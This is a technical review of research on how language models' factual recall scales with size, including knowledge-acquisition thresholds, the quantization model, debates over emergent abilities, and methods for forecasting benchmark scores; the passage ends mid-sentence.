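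### Whether parameter count still limits knowledge

In Google's August summary of the study, *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, Calderon and Yona (2026) suggest that further gains in factual accuracy may come more from better use of what models have stored than from larger models or more data. This seems to conflict with the evidence that capacity depends on parameter count and that recall keeps rising with size.

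The two lines of research sample different facts. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that models were likely to have stored, so that they could test small models too. Every fact comes from the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia page, and Wikipedia is a standard source of training text. A model that has stored 98% of these facts can improve very little on this set, but it may still lack many facts that are more obscure. On the hardest tier of Li's questions, the best models score only about 22–28%, and some of their correct answers are probably lucky guesses.

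The Google results show that size limits storage in smaller models, since the share of facts encoded rose with model size from 14% to 76% across the Gemma family. The model with 27 billion parameters still lacked about a quarter of the facts, although Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion parameters are enough to store all of English Wikipedia.

Li's test does not measure storage separately, so some failures on its hardest questions could be failures of retrieval. However, thinking helped most on questions of medium difficulty and not at all in the hardest tier. Since thinking mainly recovers facts that a model has stored, this suggests that most facts in the hardest tier are missing from the weights. This is indirect evidence that storage still limits knowledge of very obscure facts, while retrieval is the larger problem for facts that appear in an encyclopedia.

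### Refusals and post-training

Thinking had a much smaller average effect on Li's test than in the Google study. Across 30 pairs of results with and without thinking, it raised the score in 18 pairs and by an average of 2.3 points overall. The changes ranged from a gain of 17.3 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro to a loss of 11 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Li attributes most of the losses to models declining more questions when they think. The Google study excludes declined questions from its grades, so declining more often lowers a model's score much less there.

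Refusals can also make a newer model appear to have stored far fewer facts than its predecessor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% on Li's test, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. In the fifth of the seven tiers, the older model declined to answer 15% of the questions and the newer one declined 85%. Half of that tier's questions are about computer scientists and invite the model to say if it does not know the person.

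Li's fitted line converts these scores to about 1.1 trillion parameters for the older model and 49 billion for the newer one. A 22-fold reduction in size is much less plausible than a change in how readily the model answers. Sonnet 4 may also have known somewhat less, but refusals don't show whether it could have answered correctly.

OpenAI's models changed in a similar way. When GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini did not correctly answer one of the harder questions, they gave a wrong answer 98–99% of the time and declined to answer the rest of the time. The small GPT-5 models gave a wrong answer in only 3–4% of such cases. Plain accuracy therefore favors the older generation.

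Post-training can affect retrieval as well as willingness to answer. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that training a model further for a specialized field lowered its score on TriviaQA from 65% to 44%. Its scores on two multiple-choice tests stayed the same or rose slightly, which suggests that the model still stored many facts it could no longer recall. The comparison does not prove this, though, because the multiple-choice tests asked different questions.

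Reinforcement learning can have the opposite effect. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), it rewarded correct answers that a model already produced occasionally, which made those answers reliable without teaching the model new facts. The method can work only if the model sometimes produces the right answer on its own.

Post-training also changes how much a model relies on its memory when the prompt contradicts it. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Post-training made Qwen3 models 13 points less likely on average to give the remembered answer, but made the instruction-following versions of Ministral 3 about 21 points more likely to. Recall rose with model size in every family tested when the prompt contained no false statement.

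### What a recall curve measures

A model's score on a closed-book test depends on storage, retrieval and willingness to answer. Leaving out partial credit, it is

$$\text{score} = s \times r \times w + g$$

where s is the share of the tested facts that the model has stored, r is the share of those it can retrieve from the question, w is the share of those it is willing to state, and g is the share of questions it gets right by guessing. A model that stores 90% of the facts, retrieves 80% of those and states only half of what it retrieves scores 36%, before any lucky guesses. So does one that stores 45%, retrieves 80% of those and never declines.

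Parameter count directly limits only s, the share of facts a model stores, but larger models may also have a higher r, the share of stored facts they can recall. In the Gemma family, direct recall rose about 3.5-fold between 4 billion and 27 billion parameters. The share of facts stored rose 1.8-fold, and the share of stored facts recalled rose about twofold. Retrieval therefore accounted for slightly more than half of the improvement in multiplicative terms. The exact split depends on how strictly the study defines storage and recall, and it comes from one model family.

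A curve of recall against size therefore shows how the number of facts that models can retrieve and will state grows, which can be faster than the number they store. Differences in w depend mostly on developers' choices in post-training. These differences scatter models around the curve, or bend it if larger models are consistently more cautious. Apart from lucky guesses, a recall score is a lower bound on what a model has stored, and the bound is loosest for models that often decline to answer.

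## Whether facts arrive gradually or in jumps

A model's overall recall score rises smoothly with size, but models could still acquire each fact suddenly, because thousands of sudden changes at different sizes would produce the same smooth average. Whether recall looks gradual or sudden depends on which of four curves one plots.

| Facts tested | What increases | Usual shape |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | Model size | Wrong up to some size, then right, with occasional reversals |
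| A class of similarly common facts | Model size | S-shaped |
| Facts of all kinds together | Model size | Nearly straight on a logarithmic scale |
| One fact | Training time in a single run | Up after each exposure, down in between |

Some of the abruptness in the curve for a single fact comes from how answers are scored. Suppose a model assigns 30% probability to the correct founding year of a town and 35% to a wrong year. Its top answer is wrong, so it scores zero. A slightly larger model with those probabilities reversed gets full marks, though it has stored hardly any more information about the town.

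Li gives an informal example from three years of asking new models about Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o knew that the contest existed but invented the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real challenges from the 2023 contest, and by April 2026 several models could list challenges from more than one year. The example involves a group of facts, although Li describes it as a single fact arriving over time, and the best-known one, that the contest exists, came first. The newer models may have had more text about the contest to learn from, so the example does not isolate the effect of size.

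Li's main test cannot show how cleanly a single fact usually goes from unknown to known as models grow, because Li discarded the questions that a smaller landmark model got right and a larger one got wrong. The larger model may not have known some of those facts.

### Recall by class of fact

Li also fitted a separate line to each of the seven obscurity tiers, using the same 93 open models as for the overall score.

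| Tier | Points gained per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 7.2 |
| 2 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 27.5 |
| 4 | 29.7 |
| 5 | 22.4 |
| 6 | 7.7 |
| 7 (hardest) | 2.2 |

The slope is shallow for the easiest tier because even small models recall most of its facts, and for the hardest tier because even the largest open models recall few. Scores on tier 3 run from near zero for models with fewer than 1 billion parameters to 97% for the best large ones. Scores on tier 6 barely rise with size among open models, but the leading closed models do better, with GPT-5 at 44% and GPT-5.5 at 67%.

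The seven tier slopes average 15.9 points. This necessarily equals the slope for the overall score, because the overall score is the average of the tier scores. Tiers 3 to 5 account for 72% of the overall slope.

The slopes cannot show that each tier is a step function, as Li calls it, because a straight line fitted to a sudden jump can have the same slope as one fitted to a slow rise. Li's formula for each tier is a sigmoid with its own midpoint, steepness and ceiling, which rises over a range of model sizes. The way Li sorted the questions also partly determines the order of the midpoints.

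### How S-curves add up to a line

A small example shows why the average can be nearly straight when none of its parts is. Take five classes of facts with equal weight. Let the share of class i that a model recalls be

$$T_i(N) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2(\log_{10}N - m_i)}}$$

where mᵢ is the logarithm of the size at which a model recalls half of that class. Place these midpoints a factor of ten apart, from 1 billion to 10 trillion parameters.

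| Midpoint of the class | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion | 1 trillion | 10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 50% | 88% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 billion | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% | 100% |
| 100 billion | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| 1 trillion | 0% | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 10 trillion | 0% | 0% | 2% | 12% | 50% |
| **Average** | **13%** | **30%** | **50%** | **70%** | **87%** |

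Each class gains 38 points in each of the two tenfold steps next to its midpoint, and much less in the other steps. The average across classes rises by 17 to 20 points at every step, because one class starts to rise as another levels off.

As with Li's tiers, the line's straightness and slope depend on how the classes are spaced and weighted. If the midpoints were a factor of 100 apart, the average would rise by only about 10 points per tenfold increase.

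A straight overall curve is compatible with both sudden and gradual learning of individual facts. If every class jumped from 0 to 100% at its midpoint, the average would be a staircase with five steps of 20 points. If 10,000 separate facts each jumped at a different model size, each step would be a hundredth of a point, and the staircase would look like a smooth line. Telling sudden from gradual learning therefore takes controlled experiments.

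### Thresholds in mixed training text

The clearest evidence of real jumps is in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* by Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025). They trained models on ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies, modeled on Allen-Zhu and Li's. When the biographies made up a fixed share of the text, small models recalled almost none of them, but above a critical model size, accuracy quickly rose past 60%. The critical size was larger when the biographies made up a smaller share.

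The same jump appeared when the model's size stayed fixed and the biographies' share of the training text changed. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of the facts in 1.28 million biographies when they made up 30% of the training text, but 80% of the facts when they made up 40%. The jump also appeared in the loss, so scoring answers as simply right or wrong did not cause it.

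Longer training barely helped below the threshold. A model with 70 million parameters still scored near zero after about 3,000 exposures to each of 320,000 biographies, which made up 20% of its training text. Allen-Zhu and Li's models, which trained only on biographies, needed about 1,000 exposures to learn theirs. The smaller model also had enough capacity, since it could store about 140 million bits and its biographies contained roughly 15 million, assuming each carried about as much information as one of Allen-Zhu and Li's.

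Gu and colleagues explain this by how training allocates capacity. Training reduces the average loss over the whole mixture, so capacity tends to go wherever it reduces that average most. Let M be the model's capacity and r the share of biographies in the text, and suppose that the loss on web text is C + A·M^(−α). The benefit of one more unit of capacity is then

$$\underbrace{(1-r)\,A\,\alpha\,M^{-\alpha-1}}_{\text{used for web text}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \underbrace{r\,p}_{\text{used for biographies}}$$

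where p is how often each fact appears within the biographies. The benefit for web text is large in a small model and shrinks as the model grows. The benefit for biographies is constant until the model has stored them all. In a small model, all the capacity therefore goes to web text. Once the first quantity falls to the level of the second, additional capacity goes to the biographies. They are all equally common, so they all become worth storing at the same point.

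The change takes as much extra capacity as the biographies need, so it looks sudden only if they are a small fraction of what the model can hold. When a model trains only on biographies, there is no threshold because nothing competes with them for space. This is why experiments that trained models only on invented facts found linear growth.

For a single fact, the theory gives a threshold frequency in the training text:

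$$f_{\text{thres}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

To test this, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups, some much more common than others, and found the frequency at which accuracy fell below 80% in models of several sizes. The measured exponent was 1.15, compared with a predicted 1.28. A model ten times larger could therefore learn facts about 14 times rarer, rather than the predicted 19 times.

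If facts in general follow the frequency curve that Smith and colleagues estimated for scholarly concepts, a model with a threshold 14 times lower could recall almost nine times as many facts. That is close to the linear growth in the storage experiments and well above the factor of 2.6 from one version of Smith and colleagues' theory. The comparison is rough because it combines measurements from very different kinds of data.

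The theory also predicts, surprisingly, that discarding some of the biographies can raise accuracy, because each remaining one becomes more common and can pass the threshold. Gu and colleagues found that this held for a model with 410 million parameters. With all 1.28 million biographies, the model scored near zero even when they made up 30% of its text. Keeping only a quarter of them raised accuracy to 24%, and keeping 56% raised it to 40%. When they kept 62.5%, each biography was again too rare, and accuracy fell back to almost zero.

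In these experiments, one uniform set of facts usually made up 10% to 40% of the training text, whereas Wikipedia supplies less than 0.1% of the training tokens for the open OLMo 2 models. Facts in real training text also vary widely in frequency and difficulty, so they cross their thresholds at different model sizes. Gu and colleagues therefore expect jumps for individual facts but not necessarily for a mixed collection.

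They also looked for the threshold in three families of real models, using questions from Wikidata and Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for frequency. The popularity a fact needed to be recalled generally fell as models grew, at a rate that differed between families. This supports the idea that the threshold moves with scale, but it doesn't show that the threshold is sharp, because they defined it as the popularity above which a model reached 60% accuracy. Such a point would exist even if recall improved gradually with popularity.

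### One fact during a training run

Within a single training run, a model gains a fact in small increments and partly loses it between them. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) continued training partly trained versions of OLMo with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They inserted passages about invented subjects, such as "the fortieth government of Mars", and tracked the probability of the right answer at every training step. Some passages appeared once, and others ten times, 100 steps apart, either repeated exactly or reworded.

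The probability of the right answer rose soon after each exposure to the fact and then declined. With repeated exposures, the gains outpaced the losses. On this account, a fact can seem to arrive suddenly because many small increases eventually make the right answer the most probable one.

Models forgot facts quickly at first and then more slowly, losing about the same fraction of the original gain with each tenfold increase in later training steps. They forgot facts learned from identical copies faster than facts learned from reworded passages, which may be one reason that removing duplicates from training text improves models.

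The larger model gained more from each exposure to a fact than the smaller one. But a version trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than one trained on 170 billion. More training text therefore probably improves recall by repeating more facts often enough for the model to learn them, rather than by increasing what it learns from each exposure.

Chang and colleagues infer that a model can't learn a rare fact if too much time passes between exposures. If the model loses everything it gained from one exposure before the next, the gains never accumulate, however long training continues. They estimated the maximum interval by extending the forgetting curves beyond the period they measured, so its value is uncertain. Gu and colleagues' theory is based on limited capacity instead, but both explanations imply that facts below some frequency stay unlearned. The cutoff is probably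 not absolute, since the OLMo 2 models retained some usable information about entities that appeared only once in their training text.

Learning looks more abrupt at the start of training. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models from scratch on invented biographies and found three phases. First, the models quickly learned which cities, universities and employers were common. Their performance then plateaued at the level of an ideal guesser who knew those frequencies but nothing about any individual. Finally, they began to learn facts about particular people, and accuracy rose gradually.

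The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. During the plateau, the models were developing the attention patterns that carry information from a person's name to the position where the model must give the answer. Without those patterns, errors in the answer do little to adjust how the model processes the name, so it learns individual facts very slowly.

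Zucchet and colleagues checked this by starting a new model and replacing its attention patterns throughout training with those of a model that had finished the plateau. The new model had no plateau. Making some people appear more often than others shortened the plateau, and so did training on a small group first and adding everyone else later.

These results fit with the steady gains that Chang and colleagues measured. Their models had already trained on at least 170 billion tokens, so they had probably developed the general mechanisms for recall before training on the invented passages. The least trained version of the smaller model behaved much more erratically, perhaps because its mechanisms were still incomplete. If so, the sudden change in training is mainly in the ability to recall facts at all, and once a model has that ability, it accumulates facts gradually.

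### The quantization model

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) extended the idea of many small jumps from facts to everything a language model learns. They propose that knowledge and skills come in indivisible units, called quanta, each of which a network has either learned or not. A quantum could be a single fact or a skill such as continuing a sequence of numbers. (Quantization here does not mean storing weights in fewer bits.)

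The model assumes that networks learn the most frequently used quanta first, and that the k-th most used one helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^(−(α+1)). A network that has learned the first n quanta still makes avoidable errors on predictions that need the rest. Adding up those predictions gives

$$L_n - L_\infty \;\propto\; \sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \;\approx\; \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

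where L∞ is the loss that would remain with every quantum learned. If each quantum takes the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the avoidable loss falls as N^(−α), which is the form of a scaling law. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 in the Pythia models. A network ten times larger would then learn ten times as many quanta but reduce the avoidable loss by only about 17%.

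They showed that this can happen in small networks trained on 500 artificial subtasks, some far more frequent than others. Each subtask was to determine whether the sum of three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones was odd or even. Networks below a certain size failed at a given subtask and larger ones solved it, but the average loss across all 500 fell along a smooth power law as the networks grew.

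The evidence from real language models is much weaker. In the Pythia models, loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting most tokens draws on several quanta. That explanation makes the theory hard to refute, because enough small jumps can approximate any smooth curve. They acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation, and that some of the apparent jumps could be noise, since they had only one training run at each size.

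Michaud and colleagues also tried to identify quanta by grouping 10,000 tokens that seemed to rely on the same parts of a small model. The group sizes followed a power law with an exponent of about 1.24, whereas the theory predicts 1.08. Smith and colleagues note that 1.24 is close to the 1.23 they found for scholarly concepts. But Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty in their exponent at 0.2 or more, so the match may be a coincidence.

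Later work supports parts of the theory but not its central claim that learning is discrete. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power-law distribution of subtasks from more basic assumptions about data, but suggests that networks learn them gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts well how loss falls with parameter count but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. The paper proposes an alternative in which networks learn skills one after another, like falling dominoes.

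*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different models learn tasks in the same order. The researchers tracked 91 simple tasks, such as copying a word or naming a country's capital, during the training of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Tasks reached 80% accuracy in a similar order across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. The order was much less similar when the researchers ranked tasks by when a model reached a given fraction of its own best score.

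The quantization model predicts a shared order, but gradual learning could produce one too. Liu and colleagues also checked the models only about every 20 billion tokens, which is too coarse to show whether a single fact is learned suddenly. Kangaslahti and colleagues provide finer-grained evidence. According to *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), they split the training loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden.

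The theory is also useful even though it does not settle that question. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a formula for models that train repeatedly on a limited amount of text. Repeating the text does not add rare skills missing from it, so the benefit of a larger model depends on how much distinct text is available.

### What can be forecast

The share of a class of facts that a model will know is fairly predictable. In Li's fourth tier, for example, doubling a model's size adds about 9 percentage points on average, or 18 questions in every 200. Forecasting which 18 questions is much harder.

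It is hard to predict whether a model will learn a particular fact, partly because forecasters rarely know how often the fact appears in the training text. Even when Jiang and colleagues could count the appearances, their predictions for single facts were typically off by 27 percentage points. How far apart the mentions are and how they are worded also matter, as does the rest of the training text. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, models could learn almost all or almost none of the same biographies, depending on the other text they were trained on. Chance probably has some effect too. Michaud and colleagues suspect that the random starting weights partly determined which subtasks their networks learned at a given size.

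Small models can be especially misleading about a narrow subject. When a small model scores near zero, a slightly larger one might also fail, or it might recall most of the facts. A more sensitive measure does not necessarily give earlier warning of a jump, since the loss jumped along with accuracy in Gu and colleagues' experiments.

A more promising approach is to measure the threshold frequency in several small models, using facts common enough for them to learn, and extrapolate it to larger ones. Michaud and colleagues similarly suggest estimating how often a skill would help predict the training text. The extrapolation could indicate roughly how rare a fact can be for a larger model to still know it, but not whether the model would know a particular fact close to the threshold.

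## What recall implies about sudden gains in other abilities

Average recall improves smoothly as models grow, but other abilities may not. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether some abilities appear suddenly at a certain scale, and about how much of the suddenness comes from how they score tests. Recall is a useful comparison because it can improve steadily in models that make no visible progress on another task.

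### The original claim

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it, smaller ones lack it, and extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² operations of training compute, when scores rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern but needed 68 billion parameters.

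Another example was MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, including history and law. Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 billion to 280 billion did much better. Many MMLU questions depend on factual knowledge, so Wei and colleagues thought answering such questions across many topics might require a model above a certain size.

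"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" says that better training data should lower the model sizes at which abilities appear. It also acknowledges that scoring can hide progress. On six of the tasks, small models assigned steadily more probability to the right answer as they grew, while their accuracy stayed near chance. But this trend did not make it possible to predict the size at which accuracy would start to rise. The lack of partial credit also seemed an incomplete explanation for the sudden gains, because scores jumped even on multiple-choice tasks, which have no intermediate steps to credit.

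### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps came from how the tasks were scored. Suppose a task has k steps and a model gets each one right independently with probability p. If the model gets credit only when every step is right, its expected score is p^k. The table shows this score for ten steps.

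| Probability of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Score on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 34.9% |

Each row adds ten percentage points to the probability of getting a step right. The first increase adds half a point to the score and the last adds 24. Someone who saw only the last column might conclude that the ability appeared near the end, although the model improved by the same amount each time.

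Schaeffer and colleagues combined this with a scaling law. If the loss on each step is (N_c/N)^α, the probability of getting it right is e raised to minus that loss, so

$$\text{accuracy}(N) = e^{-k\,(N_c/N)^{\alpha}}$$

On a logarithmic scale of model size, increasing k shifts this curve toward larger models without changing its shape. So in the same range of sizes, scores on a one-step task may be levelling off while scores on a ten-step task are only starting to rise.

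Small test sets make the jump look sharper. A model that answers 0.1% of questions correctly on average has about a 90% chance of getting nothing right on a test of 100 questions, but would get about ten right on a test of 10,000. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic questions, even the smallest GPT-3 model scored above chance. When they counted the wrong digits in each answer instead of requiring the whole answer to be right, scores improved smoothly with model size.

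"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined the emergent abilities that other researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of these cases used one of two all-or-nothing scores. One requires an exact match with the reference answer, and the other gives credit only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct multiple-choice option. This is strong evidence that the choice of score matters, and that choice explains the arithmetic results well. But it does not show that every ability improves smoothly, because some might still improve suddenly under a score that gives partial credit.

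### Questions that need several facts

The same calculation applies to questions that require more than one fact. To name the birthplace of the composer of the *Enigma Variations*, a model must recall that Edward Elgar wrote them and then where he was born. The table uses recall scores from Li's fitted line and assumes that the facts are independent.

| Parameters | One fact | Two facts | Three facts | Five facts |
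|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 24% | 6% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 billion | 40% | 16% | 6% | 1% |
| 100 billion | 56% | 31% | 18% | 6% |
| 1 trillion | 72% | 52% | 37% | 19% |

Recall of a single fact rises by 16 points at each step, but the score on questions that require five facts rises by about one point, then about five, then about 14. Steady growth in recall can therefore look like a late surge in the ability to answer complicated questions.

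But the facts are not independent. A model that knows one fact about a famous composer probably knows others. Suppose half the questions are about famous subjects, where the model recalls each fact 90% of the time, and half are about obscure ones, where it recalls each fact 10% of the time. Its average recall is 50%, so assuming independence gives 12.5% for three-fact questions. The actual figure would be about 36.5%, nearly all of it from the famous subjects. When the facts in a question are about equally well known, multiplying their average recall rates gives figures that are too low, and the late surge is weaker than those figures suggest.

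Independence can also fail in the other direction, because a model may know every fact and still not combine them. The compositionality gap is the share of questions a model gets wrong even though it gets each part right separately. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarizes earlier studies in which models retrieved the intermediate answer (Elgar, in this example) but their later layers often did not use it.

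*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) measured this gap on four two-step tasks. It fell from 72% in a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters to 39% in one with 405 billion, but did not shrink between 70 billion and 405 billion. If a model recalls each of two facts 72% of the time, multiplying the recall scores gives 52%, but a gap of 39% reduces this to 32%. Reasoning models did better, with OpenAI's o4-mini reducing its gap from 49% to 18%.

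Size may not help at all if training never teaches a model to combine facts. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models of every size tested answered questions about single facts almost perfectly but did no better than chance on questions that combined two or three facts. The paper attributes this failure to pre-training, not to a lack of capacity. A forecast based on recall alone would have badly overestimated how well these models could combine facts.

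### The same references scored two ways

Smith and colleagues' study of scholarly references lets us test the scoring argument on recall itself. Their main score gives partial credit, but they also scored the same references only on whether the model gave the exact title of a real paper. The coefficient for model size rose from 1.48 to 2.08, while the fit was almost equally good (R² of 0.599 and 0.604). They attribute the steeper slope to all-or-nothing scoring.

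The fitted curve rises from 10% to 90% over roughly a 930-fold increase in parameters with partial credit, and over about a 130-fold increase with exact-title scoring. Stricter scoring therefore makes the rise considerably steeper, but it still spans more than two orders of magnitude in model size. The table shows what the two formulas give for a topic with 38,000 published works.

| Parameters | Partial credit | Exact title |
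|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4% | 2% |
| 8 billion | 15% | 14% |
| 70 billion | 41% | 54% |
| 405 billion | 68% | 85% |

Exact-title scoring gives higher results than the main score for the larger models, probably because a reference with the right title and the wrong year still gets full marks. It is therefore not simply a harsher version of the main score, but measures something partly different. The change in slope supports the scoring argument but is not a clean test of it.

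### Thresholds that remain with better scoring

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence against the view that sudden gains come only from how tests are scored. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They then compared scores on 12 tests with each model's pre-training loss instead of its size.

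Closed-book recall improved smoothly from the start. On TriviaQA, the correlation between score and loss was −0.994, even though the test required an exact match. But scores on MMLU, C-Eval (a Chinese exam), and GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose gradually. Models of different sizes followed the same curve, so a smaller model trained for longer could also reach the threshold.

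Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which can register very small improvements. The threshold remained. They also used the Brier score, the measure with which Schaeffer and colleagues had made some jumps disappear. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities given to all the options, so lower is better. This score did improve before the threshold, but only toward 0.75, which is what a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of 25%:

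$$(1-0.25)^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$$

The early improvement could have come just from the models becoming less confident in wrong answers, so it did not show that they were learning any correct ones.

The contrast between TriviaQA and MMLU matters because both require factual knowledge. One explanation is that models learn the facts before they learn to answer multiple-choice questions. Du and colleagues doubt that the format is the main reason, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start. They think MMLU is simply harder. But RACE provides an article with its questions, so the format might be easier to learn there.

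The finding is strong evidence that scores start to improve only after a threshold, but not that they then leap from failure to mastery, since they climbed gradually. Du and colleagues did not apply continuous scoring to GSM8K, so the GSM8K threshold could still partly result from requiring exact answers. The value of 2.2 applies only to their training text and their method of splitting text into tokens.

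### Chance differences between training runs

Most studies of emergence train one model at each size, so they can't separate the effect of size from luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines details such as the starting weights. The models learned to add numbers with up to 35 digits and were then tested on adding 40-digit numbers.

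At many model sizes, the runs split into one group that mostly succeeded and another that mostly failed. As size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. The split remained when Zhao and colleagues scored the models by loss, so exact-match scoring had not caused it.

Suppose 30% of runs succeed at one size and 60% succeed at the next. A researcher who trains one model at each size has a 42% chance of seeing failure followed by success, which looks like emergence, and a 12% chance of seeing success followed by failure, which looks as if scale had removed the ability. In both cases, the probability of success has only doubled.

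Zhao and colleagues also found a real minimum size. Highly successful runs first appeared when the models had three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. The ability becomes possible at this minimum size, but the visible jump in a single series of models can come at a much larger one.

Training large models hundreds of times was too expensive, so the researchers gave parts of a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters new random weights and trained it further, repeating this 80 times. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the training data, some versions scored near zero because they failed to give valid answers, while others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. A model with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored around or above that level. The experiment therefore mainly shows that learning the answer format can depend on luck, and is weaker evidence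 about knowledge of the subjects.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found similar variation within training runs. They tracked simple abilities, such as continuing a repeated sequence, in Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten random seeds at each size. The probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped from one checkpoint to the next, at a different time for each seed. Larger models usually learned earlier, and all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned the sequence task.

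The jump happened when the models learned particular attention patterns. Copying these patterns into the checkpoint just before the jump gave it most of the ability. The period before the jump resembles the plateau that Zucchet and colleagues found before models began to learn individual facts. Recall can grow gradually after that plateau, but an ability that depends on a single mechanism may improve little until the model learns that mechanism.

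*PolyPythias* (2025) reports that scores on standard benchmarks were largely stable across 50 Pythia training runs, probably the same runs that Baherwani and colleagues used. The two results are compatible because a benchmark averages over many questions, which can largely cancel out differences in when each run learns a particular skill. Baherwani and colleagues could see those differences because they tested one prompt at a time.

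### Predicting a score from smaller models

Whether a benchmark score is predictable depends heavily on whether small models already score above chance. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted accuracy Q directly to training compute C with

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

where A and α are constants for each test. This has the same form as the accuracy formula that Schaeffer and colleagues derived, with compute in place of parameter count. Across 12 tests, it predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute with an average error of 2 percentage points. The error was 2.6 points on TriviaQA and 5.6 on GSM8K. But Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula only to models that scored at least five points above chance, so it says nothing about when a flat score will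 begin to rise.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) is less encouraging. It re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). Scores on the others were noisy, showed no trend, got worse with scale at some point or rose abruptly. One task improved smoothly in one study but irregularly in another that used the same kinds of training text and a different setup. The 39% is specific to these tasks and to a strict standard of predictability, which also excluded S-shaped curves.

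Poorly trained small models can also distort a forecast. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found no visible scaling law in small models when they tried 4 combinations of training settings at each size, but found an accurate one when they tried 256. Larger models were much less sensitive to these settings. The experiments measured loss, but an ability could likewise seem to appear with scale because the smaller models had not been trained well enough to show it.

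Forecasting is hardest when every available model scores near chance. Even with 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 failed at Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be responsible. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance without the changes they had proposed.

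Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to get a signal from models that still fail. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, allows weaker models to succeed, and more examples allow even weaker models to do so. Snell and colleagues measured the pre-training loss E at which scores began to rise after fine-tuning on D examples, and fitted

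$$E(D) = a(\log D)^{b} + c$$

They then reduced D to the handful of examples that a prompt normally contains, which gives the loss at which a model should succeed without fine-tuning. In the best cases, they could predict when performance on MMLU and GSM8K would start to improve using models trained with about a quarter of the necessary compute. On two other tests, they needed models trained with about half. The method is a real advance over extrapolating a flat line, but predicting across a fourfold increase in compute is still much less than predicting across a tenfold one.

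A more recent method looks much further ahead. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, make each problem easier by revealing part of a worked solution or by letting a stronger model influence the answer. Small models that score near zero on the original problem improve smoothly as the hints become stronger. Leaving out terms for the lowest and highest possible scores, the formula is

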